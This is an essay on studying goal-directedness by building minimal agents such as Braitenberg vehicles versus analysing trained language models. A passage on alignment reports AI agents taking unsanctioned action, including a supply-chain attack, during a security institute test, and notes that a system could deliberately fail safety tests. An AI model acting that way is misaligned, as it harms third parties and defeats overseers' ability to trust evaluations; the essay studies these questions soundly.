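# Building minimal agents to study goal-directedness, compared with analysing trained models

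## Two ways to study how a system pursues a goal

A thermostat, a foraging ant and a chess program all act in ways that tend to bring about a particular outcome. Researchers can study how such a system works in two ways. With the synthetic method, they build a small system that behaves like this and study it. With the analytic method, they observe an existing system and take it apart. The choice matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because its researchers now face systems that act on their own and whose inner workings nobody designed.

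### A robot and a language model

*From Bricks to Brains* (Dawson, Dupuis and Wilson, 2010) gives instructions for a LEGO robot based on a thought experiment by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. The robot has two light sensors and two motors, one for each rear wheel. Each sensor controls one motor, and more light makes that motor's wheel turn faster. Suppose the builder connects the left sensor to the right motor and the right sensor to the left motor. A lamp on the left shines more strongly on the left sensor, so the right wheel turns faster and the robot turns left, towards the lamp. Once it faces the lamp, the two readings even out and it drives straight on. If each sensor is connected to the motor on its own side instead, the robot turns away from the lamp. The builder knows this whole mechanism before switching the robot on.

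The builder doesn't know what the robot will do in a particular room. A student on a robot-building course made two of these vehicles and mounted a light on the back of one, hoping that the other would follow it in a convoy. It never did, even after she made stronger lights with their own battery packs. Other people watching could see that the lights were affecting the robots' movements in complicated ways, but she missed this because she was looking for one robot to follow the other. Dawson and colleagues tell the story as a warning against building with one target behaviour in mind. It also shows that knowing all of a robot's parts can be little help in predicting its behaviour.

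A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program has tuned on enormous amounts of text. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave one such model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a series of mazes. They wrote each maze out as text, told the model to reach the goal square, and let it move one cell at a time. They gave it the whole maze at every step, so it had no need to explore or remember. The researchers had written the instruction and could compute the best route, but they did not know whether the goal of reaching the square actually organised the model's behaviour or, if it did, by what mechanism.

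The behavioural evidence was mixed. The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping start and finish, made no significant difference, as one would expect of a system heading for the goal. When the researchers added a key and a locked door that blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Where two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time.

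The goal "reach the square" fits most of the record, but so do "reach the square, and collect keys when that takes few extra moves" and "do what a player of this kind of game would do". The goal is underdetermined, meaning that several different mechanisms fit the same observed behaviour. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games during its training, but counting moves can't confirm this.

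The researchers therefore trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the network's internal activity to guess what each cell of the maze contains. It got around 70% of the cells right. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct in the maze as the probe reconstructed it. Some of that agreement must be luck, as there are only four possible moves, but it suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal picture of the maze. The researchers also tried a causal intervention, which means changing one part of a system and observing the effect. They overwrote internal activity to represent the goal or the agent in a different place. The model's moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and they leave the causal question open.

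We know the robot's mechanism but not how it will behave, whereas anyone can generate as much of the language model's behaviour as they like without knowing the mechanism behind it. Dawson and colleagues describe this contrast as forward and reverse engineering, using three steps from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The first step is to find out how each part works, the second is to find out how each part interacts with its neighbours, and the third is to find out how those interactions combine to produce what an outsider sees. Forward engineering takes these steps in order, while reverse engineering starts from what an outsider sees and works back to the parts.

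### Agents, policies and rewards

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *A Matter of Time* (2026) lists six notions that writers on agency switch between, including self-maintenance, anticipation and autonomy. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* takes one approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: something counts as an agent if people can predict it more easily by treating it as having beliefs and desires. In AI policy, the word usually refers to systems that can plan, reason and use tools to complete real tasks, as in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A less demanding definition is enough to begin with. An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. By this definition, the LEGO robot and the maze-walking model are both agents.

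An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed. Researchers write it as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. The robot's policy is determined by its wiring and the language model's by its billions of weights. Arghal and colleagues had to estimate the language model's policy by running the model repeatedly on the same maze and counting how often it moved in each direction.

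A reward is a number that a training program assigns after each step, high when the outcome is what the programmer wants. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, the program records the rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The algorithm is usually designed to maximise a discounted total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the goal square gives a reward of 1, every other square gives 0, and γ is 0.9. Reaching the goal on the fifth step then gives a total of about 0.66, and reaching it on the tenth gives about 0.39, so the shortest path has the highest total. The LEGO robot has a policy but no reward, and it never learns.

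Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour centres on bringing about some outcome. This definition is informal, and there are several competing formal ones. *[Interim research report] Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models* separates the intention to fulfil a goal from competence at fulfilling it. The distinction is useful because a lack of either can cause a failure. A model that gets lost in a large maze may be pursuing the goal as steadily as ever but navigating badly. A system can also be goal-directed to only a limited degree. When someone moves the lamp, the LEGO robot turns to follow it, but if a low wall is in the way, the robot drives into the wall and stays there because it has no mechanism for making a detour.

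A minimal agent is a system with only the parts needed to produce the goal-directed behaviour under study. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) defines the term more formally, as a computational system whose components include a goal condition, which is a set of combined states of agent and environment that count as success. The LEGO robot has no such component. An observer can write down "near the lamp" as its goal condition, but nothing in the wiring corresponds to it. Much of the interest in very simple machines comes from cases like this one.

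### Designed, evolved and trained agents

Building an agent doesn't guarantee that the builder understands it. That depends on where the mechanism came from.

In a designed agent, such as the LEGO robot, a person wrote the mechanism by hand. The robot's builder can explain any odd behaviour by tracing it to parts she chose.

To evolve an agent, an experimenter generates a population, scores each member on some task, keeps the best, copies them with random changes, and repeats this for many generations. She writes the scoring rule but does not design the agent's mechanism, which results from selection. Evolved designs can also be built physically. *Emergence in artificial life* (Gershenson, 2022) mentions xenobots, small multicellular bodies that researchers designed by artificial evolution and then constructed from frog embryo cells.

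A training algorithm, such as reinforcement learning, produces a trained agent's mechanism by adjusting a network's weights. Here too the builder chooses the task and the score and has to discover the mechanism afterwards. This can be hard even when the network is small. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an attempt to understand an agent with 5 million parameters, roughly four thousand times smaller than GPT-OSS-20B, that played a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. One approach used probes to find the agent's internal representations of intermediate goals, then used those representations to try to redirect it to other goals, with little success. The overall conclusion was that the agent had reflexes an experimenter could at least partly redirect, but no long-range reasoning about goals that could be redirected. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, from the Kempner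 Institute, went further and studied a trained foraging agent with techniques that neuroscientists had developed to study animals and their brains.

A researcher who evolves or trains a small agent uses both methods. She builds the agent, then has to analyse it like any other unfamiliar system. Building it still helps, because she can fix the environment, the score and the starting point, and rerun the whole process with one of them changed. Gershenson makes a similar case for artificial life, whose practitioners build simulations, robots and artificial cells to understand living things, and can control these more precisely than a biologist can control an organism. But controlling the conditions is less informative than knowing the mechanism, and a researcher starts with both only if she designed the agent's mechanism herself.

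### Why alignment research asks about goals

On 28 July 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving their research systems during a routine test of hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the transfers to AI agents that had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October, AISI published a further inquiry into why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they depend on. Although AISI had set up the test itself and had records of what the agents did, it still had to investigate afterwards to work out why they did it.

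Good behaviour raises the same difficulty. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, whenever doing so served those goals. Its good behaviour would then be weak evidence of what it would do if circumstances changed.

Alignment researchers also want to know how goals arise, since a trained agent's goal may not match its reward. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Nate Soares (2023) expects trained systems to end up pursuing things that were only correlated with reward during training. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured whatever spread a person's genes, and people ended up with a taste for ice cream. One biological precedent is weak evidence for a forecast about machines. Still, if the conjecture about the useless key is right, GPT-OSS-20B shows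 a mild version of the effect, because it is drawn to something that usually accompanied success but no longer matters.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that a system's goal can be identified objectively. A mouse in a maze might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. One can always describe the goal more finely, and they see no general way to decide between the descriptions. On their view, a measurement of goal-directedness indicates only how well some formal model fits a system. They still propose building simulations of agents in a realistic environment to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges there.

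The most general attempt at an answer is agent foundations, a small field that seeks a mathematical account of what an agent is. Its March 2026 conference at Carnegie Mellon University was planned for about 35 people (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing*). Alex Altair (2023), in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, compares the hope for such an account to what Newton did for motion. In his informal terms, optimisation is the steering of a system's state into a smaller region of its possible states. An agent does something like maximising a utility function, which assigns each outcome a value, and has something like a boundary and a world model, an internal representation it can use to predict the results of its actions. Altair keeps a list of cases that any finished theory should sort out, including a ball rolling down a hill and a bottle cap that keeps water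 in. The cap holds the water to a small set of states, but hardly anyone would call it an agent, and a good definition should explain why. Altair works by proof and sees no use for experiments in this work (*Agent foundations*, 2025), a view other researchers dispute.

### What a built agent can provide

A small built agent could help with these problems in four ways, and success in one doesn't imply success in the others. The synthetic method's value to alignment research depends on how much it helps in these ways.

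A minimal agent can be an existence proof, a working example showing that a mechanism can produce a behaviour. Researchers who studied how female crickets track singing males had typically proposed one mechanism for locating the song and others for analysing it. Barbara Webb and her colleagues built a robot whose four artificial neurons only steered it towards sound. Dawson and colleagues recount that the robot also behaved as if it analysed songs, and did worse when the experimenters altered the interval between syllables. That behaviour therefore doesn't require a separate song analyser, though only work on real crickets can settle whether they have one anyway.

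Built agents can also test definitions of goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues propose that a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising for this outcome" predicts its behaviour well. Rajcic and Søgaard apply this definition to an imaginary mouse in a maze with no cheese. No route is better than any other, so aimless wandering looks the same as the pursuit of cheese. One reply is that the proposal's mathematics gives a score of zero for any outcome that a system can't affect, but the argument then depends on what "affect" means. If they were discussing a real machine, both sides could at least agree on what it senses and what it can do.

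Planting a known goal in a system lets researchers test methods of detecting goals, because they can check whether a method finds it. Rajcic and Søgaard ran a test of this sort. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a separate classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals have no unique signature in a network's weights. That conclusion may be too strong, because the tasks consisted of sorting points into two groups, which is barely a goal, and a detector that reads internal activity while a network runs has more information than one that reads weights alone. Still, they could be certain that the classifier had failed, because they knew which task each network had learned.

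It is hardest to use a small agent to predict how larger systems will behave. Finding that an agent with 5 million parameters runs on reflexes may not tell us whether GPT-OSS-20B does too. Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict the large model's next moves from its internal activity before it had begun to reason in text. The decoder got the next five moves exactly right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time, though guessing that the model tends to keep going straight would do better. The model's activity does seem to contain some trace of a plan several steps long. This doesn't flatly contradict the small-agent result, because the games were different and the small-agent study concerned reasoning that an experimenter could redirect towards a new goal. Even so, nobody could have predicted one finding from the other. Rajcic and Søgaard call the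 general problem "link uncertainty", a term they borrow from the philosopher Emily Sullivan and use to include doubt about how well a simulated situation matches the real one.

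## Braitenberg's argument that building is easier than inferring

The design of the LEGO robot with two light sensors comes from Valentino Braitenberg's short 1984 book, *Vehicles: Experiments in Synthetic Psychology*. Braitenberg had spent years counting nerve fibres in flies and synapses in mice. In the book he imagined a series of machines, each a little more complicated than the last, and asked what people would make of them if they could only watch. He drew from this a "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". According to *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a page about a simulator of the machines, the law means roughly that guessing a machine's internal structure by watching it is much harder than creating a structure that behaves that way.

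Dawson and colleagues, who call this idea "downhill synthesis", quote two of Braitenberg's reasons for thinking that building is easier than inferring. One is that people who analyse a mechanism "tend to overestimate its complexity". The other is that analysis is a form of induction, in which "one has to search for the way", while invention is closer to deduction and follows a straight path. *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"* (2001), a set of course notes from Brown University, attributes a further reason to him, that several different machines can produce the same behaviour.

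### Vehicles 1 to 4

Vehicle 1 has one sensor and one motor. The motor runs faster when the sensor picks up more of whatever it responds to, such as warmth, so the vehicle moves quickly through warm places and slowly through cold ones. It only drives forwards, and it changes direction only when something knocks it off course. Braitenberg thought people would call even this machine alive.

Vehicle 2 is the model for the LEGO robot. Its connections are excitatory, so more stimulation makes a motor run faster. Vehicle 2a has uncrossed wires and avoids light, while Vehicle 2b has crossed wires and seeks it. Braitenberg wrote that an observer would call 2a a coward and 2b aggressive, because 2b speeds up as it nears a lamp and rams it.

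Vehicle 3 has inhibitory connections, which slow a motor down as stimulation rises. In Vehicle 3a the wires are uncrossed, so the motor nearer the lamp slows down more, and the vehicle turns to face the lamp and comes to rest there. Braitenberg called this love. Vehicle 3b, which he called an explorer, has crossed wires. It also slows down near the lamp, but it turns away and may head for another one. Vehicle 3c has four pairs of sensors, for light, temperature, oxygen and organic matter, and each pair can be wired differently. With uncrossed excitatory wires for temperature and crossed ones for light, it avoids hot places and rams light bulbs. Braitenberg suggested that an observer would have to credit it with values and even knowledge.

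In Vehicle 4, a motor speeds up as stimulation increases to a certain level, then slows down as it increases further. One such vehicle might repeatedly head for a lamp, turn away when the light gets too strong, and circle back. In other versions, a motor does nothing until the stimulation passes a threshold and then suddenly starts, which can look like someone pondering a decision.

The later vehicles have memory, learning and foresight. They are all imaginary, but Cosma Shalizi points out that people could build every one, and that engineers had made very similar devices in the 1940s and 1950s (*Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, a 1997 review of the book).

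### Two wirings that make the same turn

A small calculation shows how different mechanisms can fit the same behaviour. Suppose a lamp stands to the left of a vehicle, so that the left sensor reads 0.8 and the right sensor 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The wheels are 10 cm apart, so the vehicle's turning rate in radians per second is (right speed − left speed)/10. A positive rate means a turn to the left, towards the lamp.

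Vehicle 2b has crossed excitatory wires. If each wheel runs at 10 cm/s times the reading of the opposite sensor, the left wheel runs at 5 cm/s and the right at 8, so the vehicle turns towards the lamp at 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) per second. Vehicle 3a has uncrossed inhibitory wires. If each wheel runs at 10 cm/s minus 10 times the reading of the sensor on its own side, the left wheel runs at 2 cm/s and the right at 5, so this vehicle turns towards the lamp at the same rate.

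The match holds for any readings L and R. Vehicle 2b turns at (10L − 10R)/10 and Vehicle 3a turns at ((10 − 10R) − (10 − 10L))/10, and both equal L − R. An observer who records only how fast the vehicles turn therefore can't tell them apart.

| Vehicle | Wiring | Left wheel (cm/s) | Right wheel (cm/s) | Turn | Forward speed (cm/s) | Forward speed at half the light (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
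| 2a | uncrossed, excitatory | 8 | 5 | away | 6.5 | 3.25 |
| 2b | crossed, excitatory | 5 | 8 | towards | 6.5 | 3.25 |
| 3a | uncrossed, inhibitory | 2 | 5 | towards | 3.5 | 6.75 |
| 3b | crossed, inhibitory | 5 | 2 | away | 3.5 | 6.75 |

The two light-seeking vehicles do differ in forward speed, which is the average of the two wheel speeds. But an observer who sees a vehicle moving at 3.5 cm/s can't conclude that its wires are inhibitory. A vehicle with crossed excitatory wires that loses 3 cm/s to friction at each wheel would also have wheel speeds of 2 and 5 cm/s. To tell which vehicle she is watching, she has to change something, such as the brightness of the lamp. If she dims it until both sensor readings halve, Vehicle 2b slows from 6.5 to 3.25 cm/s, while Vehicle 3a speeds up from 3.5 to 6.75 cm/s. The vehicle with friction slows almost to a stop.

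She also needs the right light to tell Vehicles 2b and 3a apart. Whenever the two readings add up to 1, say 0.65 and 0.35, both vehicles run their wheels at exactly the same speeds, 3.5 and 6.5 cm/s, so she would find no difference if she happened to study them only in that light.

Some mechanisms are impossible to tell apart by changing the lighting. The Brown notes mention that certain light sensors give lower readings in brighter light. Suppose someone fits a pair of these to Vehicle 2a, which has uncrossed excitatory wires, and each sensor reads 1 minus the brightness. Each wheel then runs at 10 × (1 − brightness), which is the formula for Vehicle 3a, which has inhibitory wires. The two vehicles will behave identically even if an observer moves the lamp, dims it or adds more, so she has to open the vehicle to find out which one she has.

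### Testing the premises

Braitenberg argues for the synthetic method on the grounds that any one behaviour could come from many mechanisms, that observers overestimate how complicated the mechanism is, and that someone who builds a machine knows its mechanism and so avoids both problems.

The wiring example shows that many mechanisms can fit one behaviour, and that this problem is more serious in some cases than in others. Turning down a lamp ruled out Vehicle 2b, which left either inverted sensors or inhibitory wires. Someone who only wants to know what the vehicle will do when the lights go down doesn't need to know which it has. Underdetermination does harm when the remaining mechanisms differ in a way the observer cares about and she has no experiment that would distinguish them.

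The evidence that observers overestimate complexity is mostly anecdotal. Dawson and colleagues print a tangled line drawn by a pen on a robot. Someone who had only the line could write a program to reproduce it, adding instructions until the copy matched, but the program would be long. The robot was just following a light that had taken a complicated path. Herbert Simon made a similar point in 1969 with an ant's winding route across a beach. In *How does this relate to Minds and Machines?*, students describe a robot they built to play Wumpus World, a grid game with pits and a monster. They thought an observer would conclude that the robot sometimes committed suicide, when it was actually driving off the board towards a square that its program wrongly treated as real.

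In all of these cases, the person telling the story already knew the mechanism was simple. People who overestimate how complex simple machines are may still underestimate complicated ones. Shalizi takes the law to suggest that nature's way of doing something may not be very complicated. That was a reasonable guess about crickets, given what Barbara Webb's four-neuron robot could do. It's much less reasonable for a network with billions of weights, because the usual training methods don't force the result to be simple.

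The premise that builders know the mechanism holds for a designed machine, but not for an evolved or trained one. Even with a designed machine, knowing the mechanism may not be enough to explain the behaviour. The Brown notes make this point about engineers, who can have the entire program and still struggle to explain how it produces the robot's behaviour.

Suppose, for example, that Vehicle 4's wires cross and each wheel runs at 40s(1 − s) cm/s, where s is the reading of the opposite sensor. The speed peaks at 10 cm/s when s is 0.5. With readings of 0.3 on the left and 0.2 on the right, the left wheel runs at 6.4 cm/s and the right at 8.4, so the vehicle turns towards the lamp. With readings of 0.8 and 0.5, the left wheel runs at 10 and the right at 6.4, so it turns away. These turns are easy to calculate, but hardly anyone could use the formula to sketch the vehicle's route among three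 lamps. Braitenberg warned his readers that they would have a hard time imagining what such vehicles do. Even the builder has to switch the vehicle on and watch. Her advantage is that she can then check any explanation she thinks of against the wiring.

Even if all three premises were true, the argument would support less than it seems to. Inventing a light-seeking mechanism is easy partly because many different mechanisms work, including Vehicle 2b and Vehicle 3a, with or without the inverted sensors. Finding out what is inside a particular light-seeking machine is hard because only one answer is right. The more mechanisms that would work, the easier the builder's job is, and the less we can learn from her machine about any other. Someone who builds Vehicle 2b and understands it completely still doesn't know whether a moth works like 2b, like 3a or like neither.

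Building still helps her study the moth. She knows of one wiring that would work, and if she has built both vehicles, she also knows that dimming the lamp is worth trying.

### Opening the box

Braitenberg's law is about people who can only watch from outside. In the students' account, identifying the hidden mechanism is almost impossible "without opening up the box". Someone analysing a neural network already has the box open. She can read every weight, record the activity of every unit, run the network again on the same input, and change any number to see what happens. Nobody can do all of this with a moth. In the vehicle example, looking at the sensors and wires would answer the question that tests with lamps could not.

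Braitenberg's law, as he stated it, doesn't cover the study of trained networks, because researchers can inspect their internals. Applying it there requires a separate argument that researchers can still misunderstand a system when they can see inside it.

In *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, Marom, Meir and colleagues (2009) provide such an argument, using a version of Vehicle 2 that ran on living nerve cells. They connected the two ultrasonic sensors of a LEGO robot to a network of cortical neurons growing in culture, with each sensor stimulating a different site. After each stimulation, a computer program recorded the order in which eight of the neurons first fired. It used this order to determine which side the nearest obstacle was on and steered the robot accordingly. The robot avoided obstacles throughout a 1,500-second run.

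The researchers then imagined a neurophysiologist who knows nothing about the steering program and suspects that the network represents obstacles by its overall rate of firing, regardless of which neurons fire. They tested this idea by training a classifier on the total number of spikes in each 5-millisecond slice of a 100-millisecond window. On recordings held back from training, the classifier identified which sensor had triggered the activity about 90% of the time. Marom and colleagues knew that the steering program does not use the overall rate, because they had designed the system. Without that knowledge, many scientists would take the classifier's accuracy as good evidence that the robot steers by the overall rate.

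The neurophysiologist's theory is also cruder than the real mechanism. It discards the identity of each neuron, so if she misjudged the mechanism's complexity, she underestimated it.

The classifier had shown only that the overall rate contains information about the obstacle, not that the system uses it. The experimenters could have exposed the mistake by scrambling the order of the neurons' first spikes while leaving the total in each slice unchanged. The steering would have gone wrong, which the rate theory can't explain. In the maze study of GPT-OSS-20B, the probe likewise couldn't show whether the model used the information it contained, so it matters that overwriting the model's internal activity gave less clear results than the probe.

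Marom and colleagues accept a reviewer's point that the right experiment might reveal the design principle of a machine that has one. They are less hopeful about brains, which evolved to cope with many tasks at once and may have no single design principle. Researchers don't yet know whether trained networks are more like such a machine or a brain in this respect, and they can only find out by analysing some of them.

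### How well language models infer a hidden program

Braitenberg argued from imaginary machines and observers. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) measures how well one kind of real observer, a language model, can infer a program from its behaviour.

The hidden programs were 75 game-playing bots, fifteen for each of five games. Language models had written them for coding tournaments, and they ranged from 29 to 443 lines of code. Twelve language models acted as investigators, and each investigation lasted five rounds. In each round, the investigator received records of the hidden program playing against 20 opponents, and it could also write up to five opponents of its own, called probes, to see how the hidden program responded. It could only create situations for the hidden program through play, much as a biologist has to work through an animal's senses. It then submitted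 a program meant to behave like the hidden one.

To score a submission, Rahmani and colleagues took situations from games the hidden program had played and compared the submitted program's action with the hidden program's in each one. The distance between two actions runs from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. In BattleSnake, where the only moves are up, down, left and right, any mismatch counts as 1. In poker, folding when the hidden program didn't fold counts as 1, but betting 90 chips instead of 100 counts as a small error. Every investigator started from the same simple program for each game. The share of the distance an investigator closed is 1 − D/D₀, where D₀ is the starting program's average distance from the hidden one and D is the lowest average distance the investigator reached in any round. An investigator that started at 0.5 and got down to 0.15 would have closed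 70% of the distance.

GPT-5 did best on this measure, closing 72% of the distance on average, and GPT-oss-120b did worst, with 34%. Near-perfect copies were rare, and no model closed 99% or more of the distance on more than 7 of the 75 programs. The averages slightly overstate performance because they use each investigator's best round. Depending on the model, between 16% and 55% of investigations ended with a program worse than an earlier attempt. But a different setup can improve results, and GPT-5.5's average distance fell from 0.15 to 0.08 when Rahmani and colleagues gave it a different set of tools and more reasoning effort.

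Language models wrote these programs, and language models then struggled to reconstruct them. This doesn't directly confirm Braitenberg's law, because the two tasks differed in the same way as inventing a light-seeker and examining a moth. The original writers could submit any program that won games, while the investigators had to match a particular one.

Probes helped less than the dimmer switch example might suggest. Rahmani and colleagues ran four of the models with and without them, across 20 combinations of model and game. By their count, probing improved the result in 16, but the average improvement in distance was only 0.013. DeepSeek v4 Pro improved by 0.052 and GPT-5 by 0.013, while GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B gained almost nothing overall. They write in their introduction that probing didn't hurt any model, which is roughly true of the averages but not of individual games. In BattleSnake,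 GPT-5.4-mini finished 0.32 away from the hidden programs with probes and 0.21 away without them. The two models that benefited most made their largest gains in Halite, where repeated runs of one model varied widely in which programs were hard to recover, so some of that benefit may be noise.

This is partly because weaker models wrote poor probes. GPT-5 designed a cautious snake to survive long enough to show the hidden program's moves in many different positions. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that stayed still or did nothing, and some models wasted probes on code that didn't run. The lamp example makes experiments look easier than they are, because anyone who has written down the formulas for Vehicles 2b and 3a can see that dimming the light will distinguish them. An investigator who has never thought of inhibitory wires has no particular reason to try it.

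### Why a match falls short of a mechanism

Rahmani and colleagues compared actions, not source code, so a program could get a perfect score without working anything like the original. They acknowledge that distinct programs may behave almost identically over as many games as an investigator can feasibly play. In one BattleSnake investigation, GPT-5 concluded that the hidden program ruled out unsafe moves, headed for the nearest food, and chose a vertical move when two moves were equally good. But the snake would move the same way whether the program contained a rule favouring vertical moves or checked up, down, left and right in that order and kept the first of the best moves, without anyone having given it a preference.

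As a baseline, Rahmani and colleagues measured how close one program can come to another without any attempt to copy it. For each hidden program, they drew five others at random from a pool with near-duplicates removed, and recorded the distance to the closest. In RoboCode, a game of fighting robot tanks, that distance averaged just 0.10. Three of the four models in the probing comparison were further away than this after five rounds. A small distance in RoboCode is therefore poor evidence that an investigator has discovered how the hidden program works.

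The headline scores reflect only part of Braitenberg's law. Two programs that act identically in all the test games both get full marks, so the 28% that GPT-5 failed to close can't come from being unable to tell such programs apart. It comes from the difficulty of finding even one program that fits, including in situations the investigator hadn't seen. This is Braitenberg's point that induction has to search for the way. His point that many machines can share one behaviour would still hold if every model scored 100%.

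For some purposes a match is good enough. In a further experiment, five language models wrote bots to beat 20 of the most faithfully recovered programs. The bots won more often when the models had the recovered code than when they had only the rules of the game, and most often when they had the true source code. It is fairly safe to predict an opponent from its past behaviour if it keeps playing the same game in the same way.

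The mechanism matters when something changes. *Gears vs Behavior* describes two gearboxes that have different gears inside but the same relationship between input and output. A statistical model trained on that relationship can predict either gearbox's output very well without showing which gearbox it is. This makes no practical difference while both are intact, but if a tooth breaks, whoever repairs the gearbox needs to know which gears it contains.

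Vehicles 2b and 3a raise the same problem about goals. Both turn towards the lamp, at the same rate for any pair of readings, and an observer could reasonably describe both as seeking light. If the lamp goes out, Vehicle 2b stops, but Vehicle 3a drives off in a straight line at its full speed of 10 cm/s.

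## Testing definitions of goal-directedness on small systems

Vehicles 2b and 3a both seem to seek light while the lamp is on, but not after it is switched off. Whether either was pursuing a goal depends on how we define goal-directedness. Researchers have proposed several definitions since the 1940s, and the easiest way to see how they differ is to apply them all to the same simple systems.

Five small systems are enough to test a definition of goal-directedness. A marble released inside a bowl rolls to the bottom and stops. A thermostat switches a heater on when the room is below 20°C and off when it is above. Braitenberg's Vehicle 2b drives towards a lamp. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, separated by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, so it drifts towards food without steering. Finally, a mouse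 starts in the middle of three squares in a row, the smallest possible maze, with cheese on one side, and goes left or right.

### Feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purpose as negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the difference between the current state and some other state.

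Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) built a classification on this idea in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive otherwise. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if the error, the difference between the present state and the final one, controls the behaviour as it happens.

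The thermostat and its heater meet all three conditions. So does Vehicle 2b, which closely resembles a machine that Rosenblueth and colleagues describe. Their machine steers by the light of its target. If it overshoots, each correction can overshoot by more than the last until the machine misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

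The marble does not meet the definition because its energy came from whoever lifted it. Near the bottom of the bowl, the force on the marble points towards the centre and is proportional to the marble's distance from the centre. The same equation describes a simple feedback controller, so only the condition about energy excludes the marble.

Rosenblueth and colleagues classify the reactions of single-celled organisms as feedback without prediction. A cat chasing a mouse does predict, because it runs to where the mouse is going to be. The bacterium fits their classification less well than a thermostat does, because it can't detect how far away the food is, only whether conditions have been improving. A thermostat in a room at 17°C, three degrees from its target, can respond to the error itself. Either the definition excludes the bacterium, or "error" has to include any signal that tends to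 correlate with the error.

If the mouse sniffs, chooses a side and goes, no signal corrects it on the way. Rosenblueth and colleagues class such behaviour as purposeful but without feedback, and their examples include a frog snapping at a fly. Their test for purpose is therefore whether someone may interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal, not whether it involves continuous feedback, and they admit that this wording is vague. The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the paper on this and many other points in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*.

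### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* (2020) includes neither the energy condition nor the interpreter. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. The system includes everything involved, so the definition applies to the marble and the bowl together.

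By this definition the marble and bowl are an optimising system, though a weak one. Flint's own example is a ball in a valley. The ball still ends up at the bottom if someone moves or pushes it, but not if they put a barrier in its way or carve it into a cube. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. Flint calls this a difference in robustness, which he measures by how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb and how large they can be. A satellite isn't an optimising system, because after a nudge it stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap isn't one either, because water that gets out doesn't go back in.

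Another of his measures is retargetability, which is whether a tiny change to the system would give it a different target. The robot is highly retargetable, since altering a few memory cells could make it carry the ball to the top, but the ball alone is not. The thermostat also scores well, since anyone can turn the dial.

Flint illustrates optimising systems with a short program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it can recover and give the same answer. He takes the basin of attraction to be every number the computer can represent, but it is smaller than that. Starting from −1, the program as he prints it settles on about −1.414, the negative square root of 2. From 0, it stops at once and returns 0. From 100, the first step takes it to about −3,899, and each later estimate is further from zero.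 The program is still an optimising system, but Flint misjudged the edge of its basin even though the program is only about eight lines long.

Flint doesn't try to say which part of a system does the optimising. He thinks the question often has no answer, just as one can't say whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. This is a limitation for alignment, because if a company and its AI system together form an optimising system, people will want to know how much of the optimising would continue without the company.

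### A block in the Game of Life

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, by Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, defines robustness and retargetability precisely in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives and any other live cell dies. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. Krakovna and Kumar chose the game because its rules make no distinction between an agent and its surroundings. An AI system is likewise made of the same stuff as the world it acts on.

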